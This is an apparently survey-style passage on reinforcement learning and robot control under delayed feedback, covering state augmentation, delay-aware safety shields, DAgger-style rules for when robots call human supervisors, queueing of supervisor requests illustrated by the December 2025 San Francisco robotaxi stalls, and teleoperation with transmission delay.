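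|---|---|---|
| The observation of the state | The camera image is half a second old | Knowledge of where the pedestrian is now |
| The effect of the action | The brakes respond half a second after the command | Control over its next half second |
| The reward | The customer rates the delivery the next day | Knowledge of how well it did |

The first two create the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the total time spent on seeing, deciding and acting matters. A robot whose images are three steps old and whose brakes respond after two steps has the same problem as one with instant brakes and images five steps old.

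A late reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it does slow the agent's learning. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's analysis relies on the observation that an agent may collect a reward later than the step that caused it, provided the agent discounts the reward properly.

### Adding recent actions to the state

Suppose the delivery robot's latest image shows it just short of the kerb, and it has sent five commands since the image was taken. If they were all "forward", it may already be in the road, but if they were all "brake", it is probably still on the pavement. The robot therefore needs both the image and the five commands to choose its next action, and together they contain everything it can use.

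The classical solution therefore defines a new state that consists of the last observed state and every action since:

$$x_t=(s_{t-D},\,a_{t-D},\,\dots,\,a_{t-1})$$

With this state, the process is again an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best policy is also the best policy under the delay. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the construction to 1987 work on delayed actions and 1992 work on delayed observations.

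The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, there are $100\times4^5=102{,}400$ augmented states. A delay of 10 steps gives about 105 million. An operator might need five seconds to respond, which is 50 steps at ten steps per second, and that delay gives about $10^{32}$.

*Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) proved that no encoding avoids this growth in general. In an ordinary process, each pair of a state and an action has one probability distribution over next states. Under delay, each sequence of recent actions can lead to a different distribution, and an equivalent ordinary process needs enough states to represent them all. The paper also showed that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

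Learning is easier than planning. The robot only has to learn what each of its 4 actions does in each of the 100 states, and it can then calculate the effects of longer sequences. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, used this to bound regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps by a quantity of order

$$(D+1)^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the longest delay, up to $H$. Logarithmic factors and a term that matters less in long runs are left out. The bound contains no $A^D$. Chen and colleagues also proved that regret must grow at least like the square root of the delay.

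This regret compares the agent with the best policy that also sees everything late, so it can be low even when the delay greatly reduces the agent's reward. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent can earn a reward at only one step, by choosing an action that matches an unpredictable state. With a delay of $d$ steps, it sees that state just in time and loses nothing. If the delay is $d+1$ steps, it has to guess and loses about half the reward on average, however many episodes it plays.

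Some observations may never arrive. If each one arrives with a small probability $\lambda$, one of Chen and colleagues' bounds grows by a factor of about $1/\lambda^2$, because the agent has to see two consecutive states to learn what an action did. If a link delivers one image in ten, that factor is about 100.

### Predicting the present

Walsh and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, Model Based Simulation, which they also present in the 2009 journal version, *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback*. It works like this:

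1. Start from the last observed state.
2. For each action since then, apply its most likely outcome.
3. Take the action that would be best in the resulting state if there were no delay.

If every action has a certain outcome and the number of states is finite, this method is exact. Suppose instead that each action has its most likely outcome with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The error in the method's estimate of long-run value is then at most

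$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With $\delta=0.01$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the error is at most 0.9 on a scale that ends at 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is at most 99 on a scale that ends at 100, which is hardly a guarantee.

The method did better than this in experiments. In a small maze with reliable actions, it quickly learned the best route at every delay tested, up to ten steps. When 30% of the actions slipped in a wrong direction, it still performed about as well as a learner that planned with the full augmented state. That learner took too long to plan once the delay exceeded five steps.

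Walsh and colleagues also tested an agent that waited after each action to see the result. It reached the exit of the maze, but more slowly than necessary. It couldn't drive a car up a hill, because the car kept rolling while the agent waited, and in a world with puddles it lost points by waiting in them.

Prediction fails when an unlikely outcome matters most. If each step has a 1% chance of a surprise, the predicted state is right about 95% of the time after five steps and 61% after 50. A robot that plans only for the most likely outcome ignores the chance that a child has run into its path. In *Control in Stochastic Environment with Delays*, Yao, Florescu and Lee plan with random outcomes instead, so the designer can build an attitude to risk into the policy.

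Prediction could also make a slow mentor more useful, although this combination is unpublished. At the tram line, the mentor takes five seconds to answer the robot. When the present gap is 9.4 seconds, the robot can ask about a gap of 4.4 seconds, which is what it expects when the answer arrives. If the tram is half a second off schedule by then, local generalization with $L=0.02$ limits the loss from following the answer to one percentage point. Such losses would add up over many crossings, so the robot should still check that the real gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the one it asked about.

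### Delays that vary

When delays are random, observations can arrive out of order. Suppose a robot receives an image from step 8 that shows a parked van, and then an image from step 7 that shows a child running behind the van. The robot needs the older image even though it already has a newer one.

Lee and colleagues' "conservative" agent waits to use each observation until it reaches the maximum possible age. This makes the delay constant, so any method for constant delays applies. In simulated control tasks with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, the agent performed almost exactly as it would have with a constant delay of that length. However, it leaves fresh information unused. With delays spread evenly from 1 to 20 steps, an observation arrives after 10.5 steps on average, but the agent doesn't use it until it is 20 steps old.

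Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, use each observation as soon as it arrives. Their agent goes back to the earliest step whose observation is still missing and works forward to the present, using real observations where it has them and a learned world model's predictions where it doesn't. When a late observation arrives, the agent repeats the calculation with that observation in place of the prediction. After training on a wide range of delays, the agent performed much better when delays were shorter and only slightly worse when they were longer.

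Other methods differ in what they need to know about the delay:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) adds the current delays to the state, which helps when one long delay tends to follow another.
- *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns under random delays without knowing their distribution and without any undelayed data.
- Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, learn a model under random delays that speeds up learning on new tasks.
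- *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still assumes a fixed delay, and suggests the conservative agent as a way to extend it.

These methods aim for high average reward, but a policy can achieve that and still have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. For systems with several agents, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) recommends combining a policy that accounts for delay with a separate safety filter.

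### Late rewards and fresh starts

When only the reward is delayed, the robot can still react to what it sees. Suppose it makes $K$ deliveries of $H$ steps each, and learns the costs of each delivery some number of deliveries later. As with the delayed bandits described earlier, the bounds depend on the total delay $D_{\text{tot}}$, here counted in deliveries.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves regret bounds for the case where an opponent chooses the costs and the delays. The bounds are of order $\sqrt{K+D_{\text{tot}}}$ with full-information feedback and $(K+D_{\text{tot}})^{2/3}$ with bandit feedback. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) improves the bandit bound to match the full-information one. For 10,000 deliveries with feedback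 nine deliveries late, this lowers the bandit bound from 2,154 to 316, ignoring all other factors.

The other factors are large. Jin and colleagues' best bound is

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK}+(HSA)^{1/4}\,H\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. With 20 steps per delivery, 100 states and 4 actions, the first term alone exceeds the highest possible total cost until the robot has made 16 million deliveries. At that point, a delay of nine deliveries adds less than 1% to the bound. The main difficulty is learning how the environment works, which takes far longer than waiting for the costs.

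Both papers assume that every episode begins in the same starting state. A robot that drives into the canal therefore loses at most the rest of that delivery, and it begins the next one at the depot. With feedback nine deliveries late, it could drive into the canal on each of its first ten deliveries before it learned of the loss, adding at most 200 to its regret. Without the reset, the first accident would end the run. Chen and colleagues' bounds for late observations also rely on each episode starting afresh.

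### Praise that comes seconds late

A person who trains a robot by praising or correcting it also gives late feedback. By the time an operator presses "bad", the robot may have taken several more actions, and it has to work out which action the operator meant.

TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, divides the credit for each button press among recent actions, according to how long people usually take to respond. Suppose a press comes one to three seconds after the action that prompted it, with every delay in that range equally likely, and each action lasts half a second. Four actions then fall within the range, and each gets a quarter of the credit. From many presses, the robot learns to predict how a person would rate each action, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because it assumes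 the person has already considered each action's consequences.

A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network but still spreads feedback over recent actions. Comparing recorded clips, an approach that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) made prominent, largely replaced this kind of live scoring. People choose the better of two short clips, so their reaction time no longer matters. In both approaches, people judge an action after the agent has taken it, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

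### Shields that allow for delay

A shield, like the safety filters described earlier, replaces any proposed action that could lead to an unsafe state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that keep the agent safe even when observations arrive late.

They use the kind of game described earlier, in which the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Here the environment chooses what other road users do. When observations aren't delayed, a computer can work out every action that keeps the agent safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows these actions and blocks the rest.

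With a delay of $D$ steps, the shield needs the last observed state and the $D$ actions the agent has taken since. Suppose a car was 30 metres from a junction in the last observation. Accelerating briefly may be safe if the car has braked ever since, but braking may be the only safe action if it has accelerated. A shield without a record of those actions would have to treat both cases alike.

A state is controllable under a given delay if the agent can stay safe from there forever. An agent that can cope with one delay can also cope with any shorter one, so the set of controllable states never grows as the delay increases. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an algorithm that Fränzle and others developed from this fact. It solves the game for a delay of one, discards the uncontrollable states, and then moves on to a delay of two. This saves a lot of computation in practice, although the worst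 case is still exponential in the delay.

If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield often has several safe replacements. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two ways to score the states these might lead to:

- Controllability is the longest delay under which the agent could stay safe from that state.
- Robustness is the smallest number of steps from that state to an unsafe one.

The shield can't determine the current state exactly, so it averages the score over all the states the agent could be in. Every candidate is already safe, so the averaging affects only how often the shield has to intervene later.

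Robustness and delay tolerance can differ greatly. A robot parked beside a canal is one step from falling in, but it can safely stay parked under any delay. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, constructs a game in which a state has a fixed robustness but can tolerate an arbitrarily long delay. In tests, however, shields based on the two scores usually chose the same action, and robustness takes much less computation.

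Some safety rules require memory even without delay. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies rules about how quickly a state may change, such as limits on acceleration. It proves that a shield for rules of order $k$ must store $k$ past states.

### Tests with cars, pedestrians and a child

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with an automated driver they had made more reckless. In the first scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights, and the shield saw the other car's movements late. In the second, pedestrians approached a crossing.

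Longer delays made the shield brake earlier. In the model, a pedestrian can move one metre per half-second step, so with a three-step delay the shield has to allow for the pedestrian being up to three metres from their last observed position. The car often braked for dangers that never arose, and the shield switched on and off several times during one approach. The cars avoided a collision in every case tested and never broke the pedestrian rule.

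Computing the junction shield took 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three half-second steps. The pedestrian shield took 9, 34 and 119 seconds, up from 0.8 seconds without delay. Each further step multiplied the time by about 3.5. If that trend continued, a junction shield for a five-second delay would take about 12 days to compute. The designers need to compute it only once, before the car sets out, but the agent may have few controllable states left at such a delay.

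A simpler test measured how much performance the agent gives up. A robot collected treasures in a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent them from colliding. These are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, with replacements chosen by robustness:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
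| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures, but the guarantee against collisions still held. A worst-case guarantee can therefore hold despite late observations if the designer has a correct model of the environment, knows the longest possible delay, and starts the agent in a state that it can control under that delay.

On a real road, the model is the weak point. Cano Córdoba and colleagues divided positions and speeds into coarse steps, and made the model cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors still occasionally led to states where the shield had no safe action. The proof doesn't cover those states, though no accident followed.

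### The mentor's answer as a late observation

A shield could also protect a robot that is waiting for its mentor, though this is an unpublished extension. In the game, the environment secretly chooses which of the two ramps leads to the canal, and the operator's answer is an observation that reveals this choice $D$ steps after the robot asks. Until then, the shield would keep the robot in states from which it can still stop before the ramps.

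This works even without a limit on $D$ if the robot can stand safely at the top of the ramps indefinitely. If it can stay safe there only temporarily, the game needs such a limit to guarantee that the answer arrives in time. As with other safety filters, the designer would have to include the danger in the model beforehand.

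## Robots that decide when to call a scarce supervisor

Shields and safety filters need a model of the danger before the robot starts. Many robots have no such model and learn a task, such as driving or folding cloth, by copying a person. Over the past decade, roboticists have developed rules for when such a robot should call that person for help. These rules resemble the familiarity test in the safety proofs, but they rely on neural networks' estimates and are mainly meant to save the supervisor's time.

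### Why a robot that copies drifts off course

Suppose the delivery robot trains on recordings of its operator's driving until it picks the wrong action on only 0.1% of steps in the kinds of places the operator went. If it stayed in such places, it would average 0.1 mistakes on a trip of 100 steps. But one mistake may leave it with a wheel off the kerb, a position that doesn't appear in the recordings, and it may then get every later step wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a copier with error rate $\epsilon$ can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps, which is ten in this example.

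Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the operator label the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The operator drives, and the robot trains on the recordings.
2. The robot drives and records every state it reaches.
3. The operator labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The robot adds the labels to all its earlier data, trains again and returns to step 2.

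The data soon include positions with a wheel off the kerb. If the robot then errs on a share $\epsilon$ of the states it reaches, its total cost exceeds the operator's by at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. If the operator could get the robot back on the pavement in three steps, $u$ is about 3 and the extra cost is at most 0.3. If the wrong action sends the robot into a canal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again. DAgger therefore cures drift only where errors are recoverable.

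Delayed labels do little harm to DAgger, since the operator could label a day's driving in the evening. The number of labels is a bigger problem, because an hour of driving at ten decisions a second produces 36,000 states to label. Zhang and Cho (2016) add in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people label poorly when they don't feel the effects of their own steering, and that constant labelling exhausts them.

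### Calling when the robot expects to disagree

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains an extra network to predict whether the robot's steering will differ from the driver's by more than a threshold. When it predicts a larger difference, the driver takes over, and only those moments need labels. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which classed about 22% of the early examples as unsafe.

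SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator. A car trained only to imitate recordings completed all its laps when it could hand control to a driver, who drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the car managed without help. SafeDAgger selected 10,000 to 30,000 images per round for labelling, while ordinary DAgger gathered up to 390,000.

The "driver" was a program that knew the exact position of every car and took over instantly. Zhang and Cho also trained the extra network to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. One second of warning would cover the transmission delays that most robotaxi companies report, but not the time a person needs to understand the scene.

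### Calling when several networks disagree

A robot's proposed action can match its supervisor's by luck, so *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks for the same task and measures how much their proposed actions vary. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The robot acts only if this variance is below one threshold and the difference between the networks' average action and the supervisor's action is below another.

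Menda and colleagues tested the variance rule and the disagreement rule separately on a simulated pendulum, with each rule letting the robot act on its own in the same number of states. The variance rule let it act near states that the expert had labelled. The disagreement rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous regions, where an uninformed guess happened to match the expert's action.

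Variance is a practical substitute for the distance to the nearest recorded state, but no constant like $L$ connects it to the harm from a mistake. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity is only a proxy for safety. The proxy fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger, as a delivery robot's operator does at a tram line. They also don't offer a method for choosing the thresholds. Their rule saves less of the expert's time than SafeDAgger does, because the expert must be present for the robot's proposed action to be compared with the expert's own.

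### Fewer and longer interventions

A robot whose predicted disagreement hovers around a threshold may hand control back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, count the supervisor's burden as

$$B=L_s\,C_s+A$$

where $C_s$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $L_s$ is the time each switch takes, and $A$ is the number of actions the supervisor performs. Ten interventions of two actions each take $20L_s+20$ units of time, while two interventions of ten actions take $4L_s+20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 units against 40.

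LazyDAgger uses two thresholds. The robot calls the supervisor when it predicts that their disagreement over what to do will exceed the higher threshold, and takes back control only when the actual disagreement falls below the lower one. It can measure the actual disagreement because the supervisor is already acting. During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees more examples of recovery. This is reasonable for folding cloth but risky beside a canal, where a small error could put the robot in the water.

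In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger needed 46 to 79% fewer switches between robot and supervisor control than SafeDAgger. On a real robot arm that smoothed and folded cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials with 21 switches, while SafeDAgger succeeded in two with 53. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't call the supervisor even though its action differed greatly from what the supervisor would have done. The method also assumes that the task can pause while the supervisor takes over, so it needs a waiting action.

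### Setting the thresholds from the supervisor's time

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer specify how often the robot may call its supervisor, and calculates the thresholds for calling from that rate. It combines two signals, novelty and risk. Novelty is the variance among the outputs of five networks. Risk is one minus the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task, with later successes counting slightly less. The risk signal covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as when the robot must thread a ring over a peg.

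The designer chooses a target rate $\alpha$, such as 1% of steps. The robot then works out its thresholds like this:

1. It computes the novelty and risk of every state it has visited while in control.
2. It sorts the novelty scores and sets the novelty threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them lies above it. With 10,000 states and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold lies just below the 100th highest score.
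3. It sets the risk threshold in the same way from the risk scores.
4. During the next episode, it calls whenever either score exceeds its threshold.
5. After the episode, it adds the new states to its record and recalculates.

The supervisor hands control back to the robot when the robot's proposed action is closer to the supervisor's than it has been on average and the risk is below its past median.

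In a simulated peg task with a 1% target for supervisor calls, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The total was nearly 2% because the target applies to each signal separately. A designer who wants a total of at most about 1% could set the target for each signal to 0.5%.

The target limits the number of calls but not their length. The table gives totals for 10,000 training steps on the peg task, with the share of human control calculated from the published counts. In HG-DAgger, the human watches constantly and decides when to step in.

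| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot, but the supervisor controlled it for two of every five steps. Without either novelty or risk, ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49%.

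The thresholds also depend on how much help is available, not on how dangerous the surroundings are. In a quiet district, the robot calls for help in the most unusual 1% of states, even if all of them are harmless. After a city-wide power cut, far more than 1% of states may exceed the old thresholds, and the rule does not cap the calls. As the robot adds those states to its record, its thresholds rise and it calls less, whether or not it has become safer. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower target at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then call less often on the same streets, so it would also need a fallback policy or an easier route.

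### What the gates measure

All these rules decide when to pass control to a person by measuring expected disagreement, unfamiliarity or the chance of failing at the task. None of the four methods comes with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee for recoverable errors if the designer gradually raises the threshold for calling, so that the robot calls less and less often.

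Good test results don't replace a safety guarantee. With a supervisor on call, ThriftyDAgger's trained robot completed 20 of 20 peg trials, but a robot that fails 14% of the time would still complete all 20 about 5% of the time. A robot at a tram line needs a failure rate thousands of times lower, and showing that by testing takes thousands of times as many trials.

Newer gates mostly address thresholds that no longer suit a robot once it has learned more. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a gate to imitate human decisions about when to step in, so its requests for help change as the robot improves. *CubeDAgger* (2025) keeps the threshold fixed and trains the networks so that their variance stays near or below it. It also combines the networks' proposed actions to avoid abrupt changes in action when control switches.

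*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how far a task has progressed, and calls for help based on how those estimates change over two timescales. This avoids retraining the gate. In simulation, its robots succeeded more often on their own after each of three rounds of training, and they achieved more per unit of human effort than robots using rival methods. However, progress estimates may not reveal an imminent accident, because a robot about to roll into a canal may be making good progress until the last moment.

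Some methods do offer statistical guarantees. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a threshold with a known miss rate. In its basic form, a robot with 999 recorded prediction errors takes the 950th smallest as its threshold. The next error then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, however poor the network is, provided the next state comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

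The miss rate is an average over states, so the misses could all fall on the few dangerous ones. A constant 5% rate also allows about 50,000 misses in a million steps, whereas a guarantee against catastrophe requires the summed risk to go to zero. A robot that learns also changes which states it visits, which breaks the technique's basic condition. Some researchers have extended the technique to experts whose behaviour shifts and who give feedback only intermittently.

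### Many robots and a few people

With a fleet, the supervisors also have to choose which robot to help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study $N$ robots that share one policy and $M$ people, each of whom can help one robot at a time. Data from any intervention improve the policy for the whole fleet. A priority function gives each robot a score based on its state and the current policy, and each step goes like this:

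1. The system scores all the robots and sorts them.
2. A person who is resetting a robot, or has not yet spent a set minimum time steering one, stays with it.
3. A person who has completed the minimum also stays if that robot still has high priority.
4. Each free person goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The priority function proposed by Hoque and colleagues sends supervisors to stuck robots first, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period it sends no one to stuck robots, because supervisors' time does more good when spent teaching. This order of priority makes sense if a person can put any stuck robot back to work in a few steps. Near a tram line, a robot at risk of a collision should come first, since no one can reset it afterwards.

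They judge each method by its return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1+\text{total human time}}\right]$$

Suppose 100 robots and ten people complete 2,000 tasks with 400 units of human time. The return is about 0.50. If the people spend another 100 units saving ten robots from being wrecked, and each of those robots completes one more task, the return falls to 0.40. A designer who maximizes the return would let the robots be wrecked unless the reward includes a large enough penalty for it.

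In simulation, 100 robots shared ten supervisors for 10,000 steps in each of three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The supervisors were trained programs, and a reset took five steps. The new priority function completed more tasks than the alternatives throughout and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. But it led to more dropped cubes, probably because each reset let a hand that couldn't yet do the task try again and drop another cube.

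In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to a target, with 250 steps per arm. The new function was only slightly better. This seems to be partly because people choose freely among equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain even when it needs no help. The model of Plaut and colleagues also doesn't cover supervisors who choose this way.

### How sharing creates delay

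Hoque and colleagues assume that people switch between robots instantly and that the network adds no delay. But even with both assumptions, a robot has to wait if everyone is busy. Queueing theory gives the average wait in a simple case, with one supervisor who answers requests in order. Requests arrive at random, and the times needed to answer them follow an exponential distribution, so that most are short and a few are long. If an answer takes $s$ seconds on average and the supervisor is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, called the load, then

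$$\text{mean wait}=s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

This is because a new request has $k$ others ahead of it with probability $(1-\rho)\rho^k$. On average, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ requests are ahead of it, and each takes $s$ seconds. The table assumes five seconds per answer and ten robot decisions a second. Its last column includes the time to answer the new request as well as the wait.

| Load $\rho$ | Mean wait | Wait if $s$ is 5 seconds | Total delay $D$ in steps |
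|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $s$ | 5 seconds | 100 |
| 80% | $4s$ | 20 seconds | 250 |
| 95% | $19s$ | 95 seconds | 1,000 |
| 99% | $99s$ | 495 seconds | 5,000 |

Adding robots when a supervisor is at 80% load can greatly lengthen the wait, even though a manager might regard that supervisor as underused. If the load comes from 200 robots that each ask a question about every 21 minutes, adding 38 more raises it to 95% and nearly quintuples the wait. The delay then reaches 1,000 steps, the rough limit that the analysis of waiting gave for a million-step run with one-dimensional states. With 250 robots the load is 100%, and the queue has no stable length. In a small fleet the formula exaggerates the wait at high load, because a robot that has stopped to wait sends no new questions.

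Two changes shorten the wait without adding supervisors per robot. If two supervisors share one queue from twice as many robots, the mean wait at 80% load falls from $4s$ to about $1.8s$. The supervisor can also answer urgent questions first. If urgent questions make up 10 percentage points of a 95% load, they wait about $1.1s$ on average instead of $19s$, and the others wait about $21s$. This ordering fits the safety proof well, because most of the questions it relies on are random ones that can wait.

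Robots can spend time waiting for help even when one person supervises only three. In Hoque and colleagues' study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game, in runs of 350 steps. The robots were idle for an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger, 37 with LazyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger. They completed 9.2 tasks per run with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger.

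### The San Francisco power cut as a queue

The formula describes a steady load, but the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 produced a sudden surge in requests. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), traffic lights began to fail at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to confirm that it was safe to cross began to far exceed their usual number. Cars wait until a remote agent answers, so some stood still at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

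Waymo has not published the rate of requests. If, for those 55 minutes, requests had arrived 50% faster than the agents could answer them, the backlog would have grown to 27.5 minutes of work, and the last car in the queue would have waited that long. Suspending the service didn't end the problem immediately, because cars still had to park or drive back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The company says some of these had other causes, such as congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest.

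Cars that stopped to wait for help caused problems for other people. Some stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city counted 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, up from six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked after the suspension. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars cleared also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

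Answering requests in order may not clear such a jam. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. *Fleet-DAgger* assumes that robots are independent, and a priority function that scores each robot separately would miss that one car is blocking another.

Waymo's changes mainly reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. An internal alert now detects a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. One message that the power is out replaces thousands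 of nearly identical answers, though each car must still judge whether the junction is clear.

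## Remote control under time delay, and the move to supervising goals

Engineers who operate machines in space also came to rely on single messages that cover many situations, in their case because signals take seconds or minutes to travel. With that delay, the operator can't guide each movement, so each instruction has to cover more of the work.

### Move, then wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to grasp a small block with a remote hand. The hand could move in two directions and close its fingers, and it responded up to 3.2 seconds late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators settled on the same strategy without being told. They moved the hand, stopped, waited to see where it had ended up, and then corrected its position.

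This habit makes the time for a task predictable. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives the formula as

$$t=t_r+\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_{m,i}+t_{w,i})+(t_r+t_d)N+t_g+t_d$$

Here $N$ is the number of moves, $t_r$ the operator's reaction time, $t_{m,i}$ the length of move $i$, $t_{w,i}$ any pause after that move beyond the delay, $t_g$ the time to grasp the object, and $t_d$ the delay. Delay therefore adds $(N+1)\,t_d$ to the time the same moves would take without it.

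A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip at five to six seconds if the signal goes through a relay satellite. The table assumes one second per move, one second to grasp, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and no extra pauses.

| Moves | No delay | 2.6 seconds | 6 seconds |
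|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 s | 22.8 s | 43.2 s |
| 10 | 13.2 s | 41.8 s | 79.2 s |

Ferrell found that the number of waits grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to the target and the permitted error, as one would expect if each move removes a fixed share of the remaining error. Suppose the hand starts 32 cm from the target, must stop within half a centimetre of it, and cuts the remaining distance to a quarter with each move. It needs three moves, and a tolerance four times as strict adds only one more.

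Black repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, while a loop of videotape delayed their picture by 3.5 seconds. The tasks took about ten times as long as without delay, and the time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay hampered final positioning most, because people had been finding the hole by wiggling the peg around it, which is impossible when each wiggle takes 3.5 seconds to appear.

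### Delays of a fraction of a second

Much shorter delays also affect people. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators of a simulated robot overshot their targets, waited and reversed as the delay grew towards 200 milliseconds. Reducing the delay further once it was below about 100 milliseconds helped little. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Motional's 380-millisecond round trip to its remote helpers is above that range.

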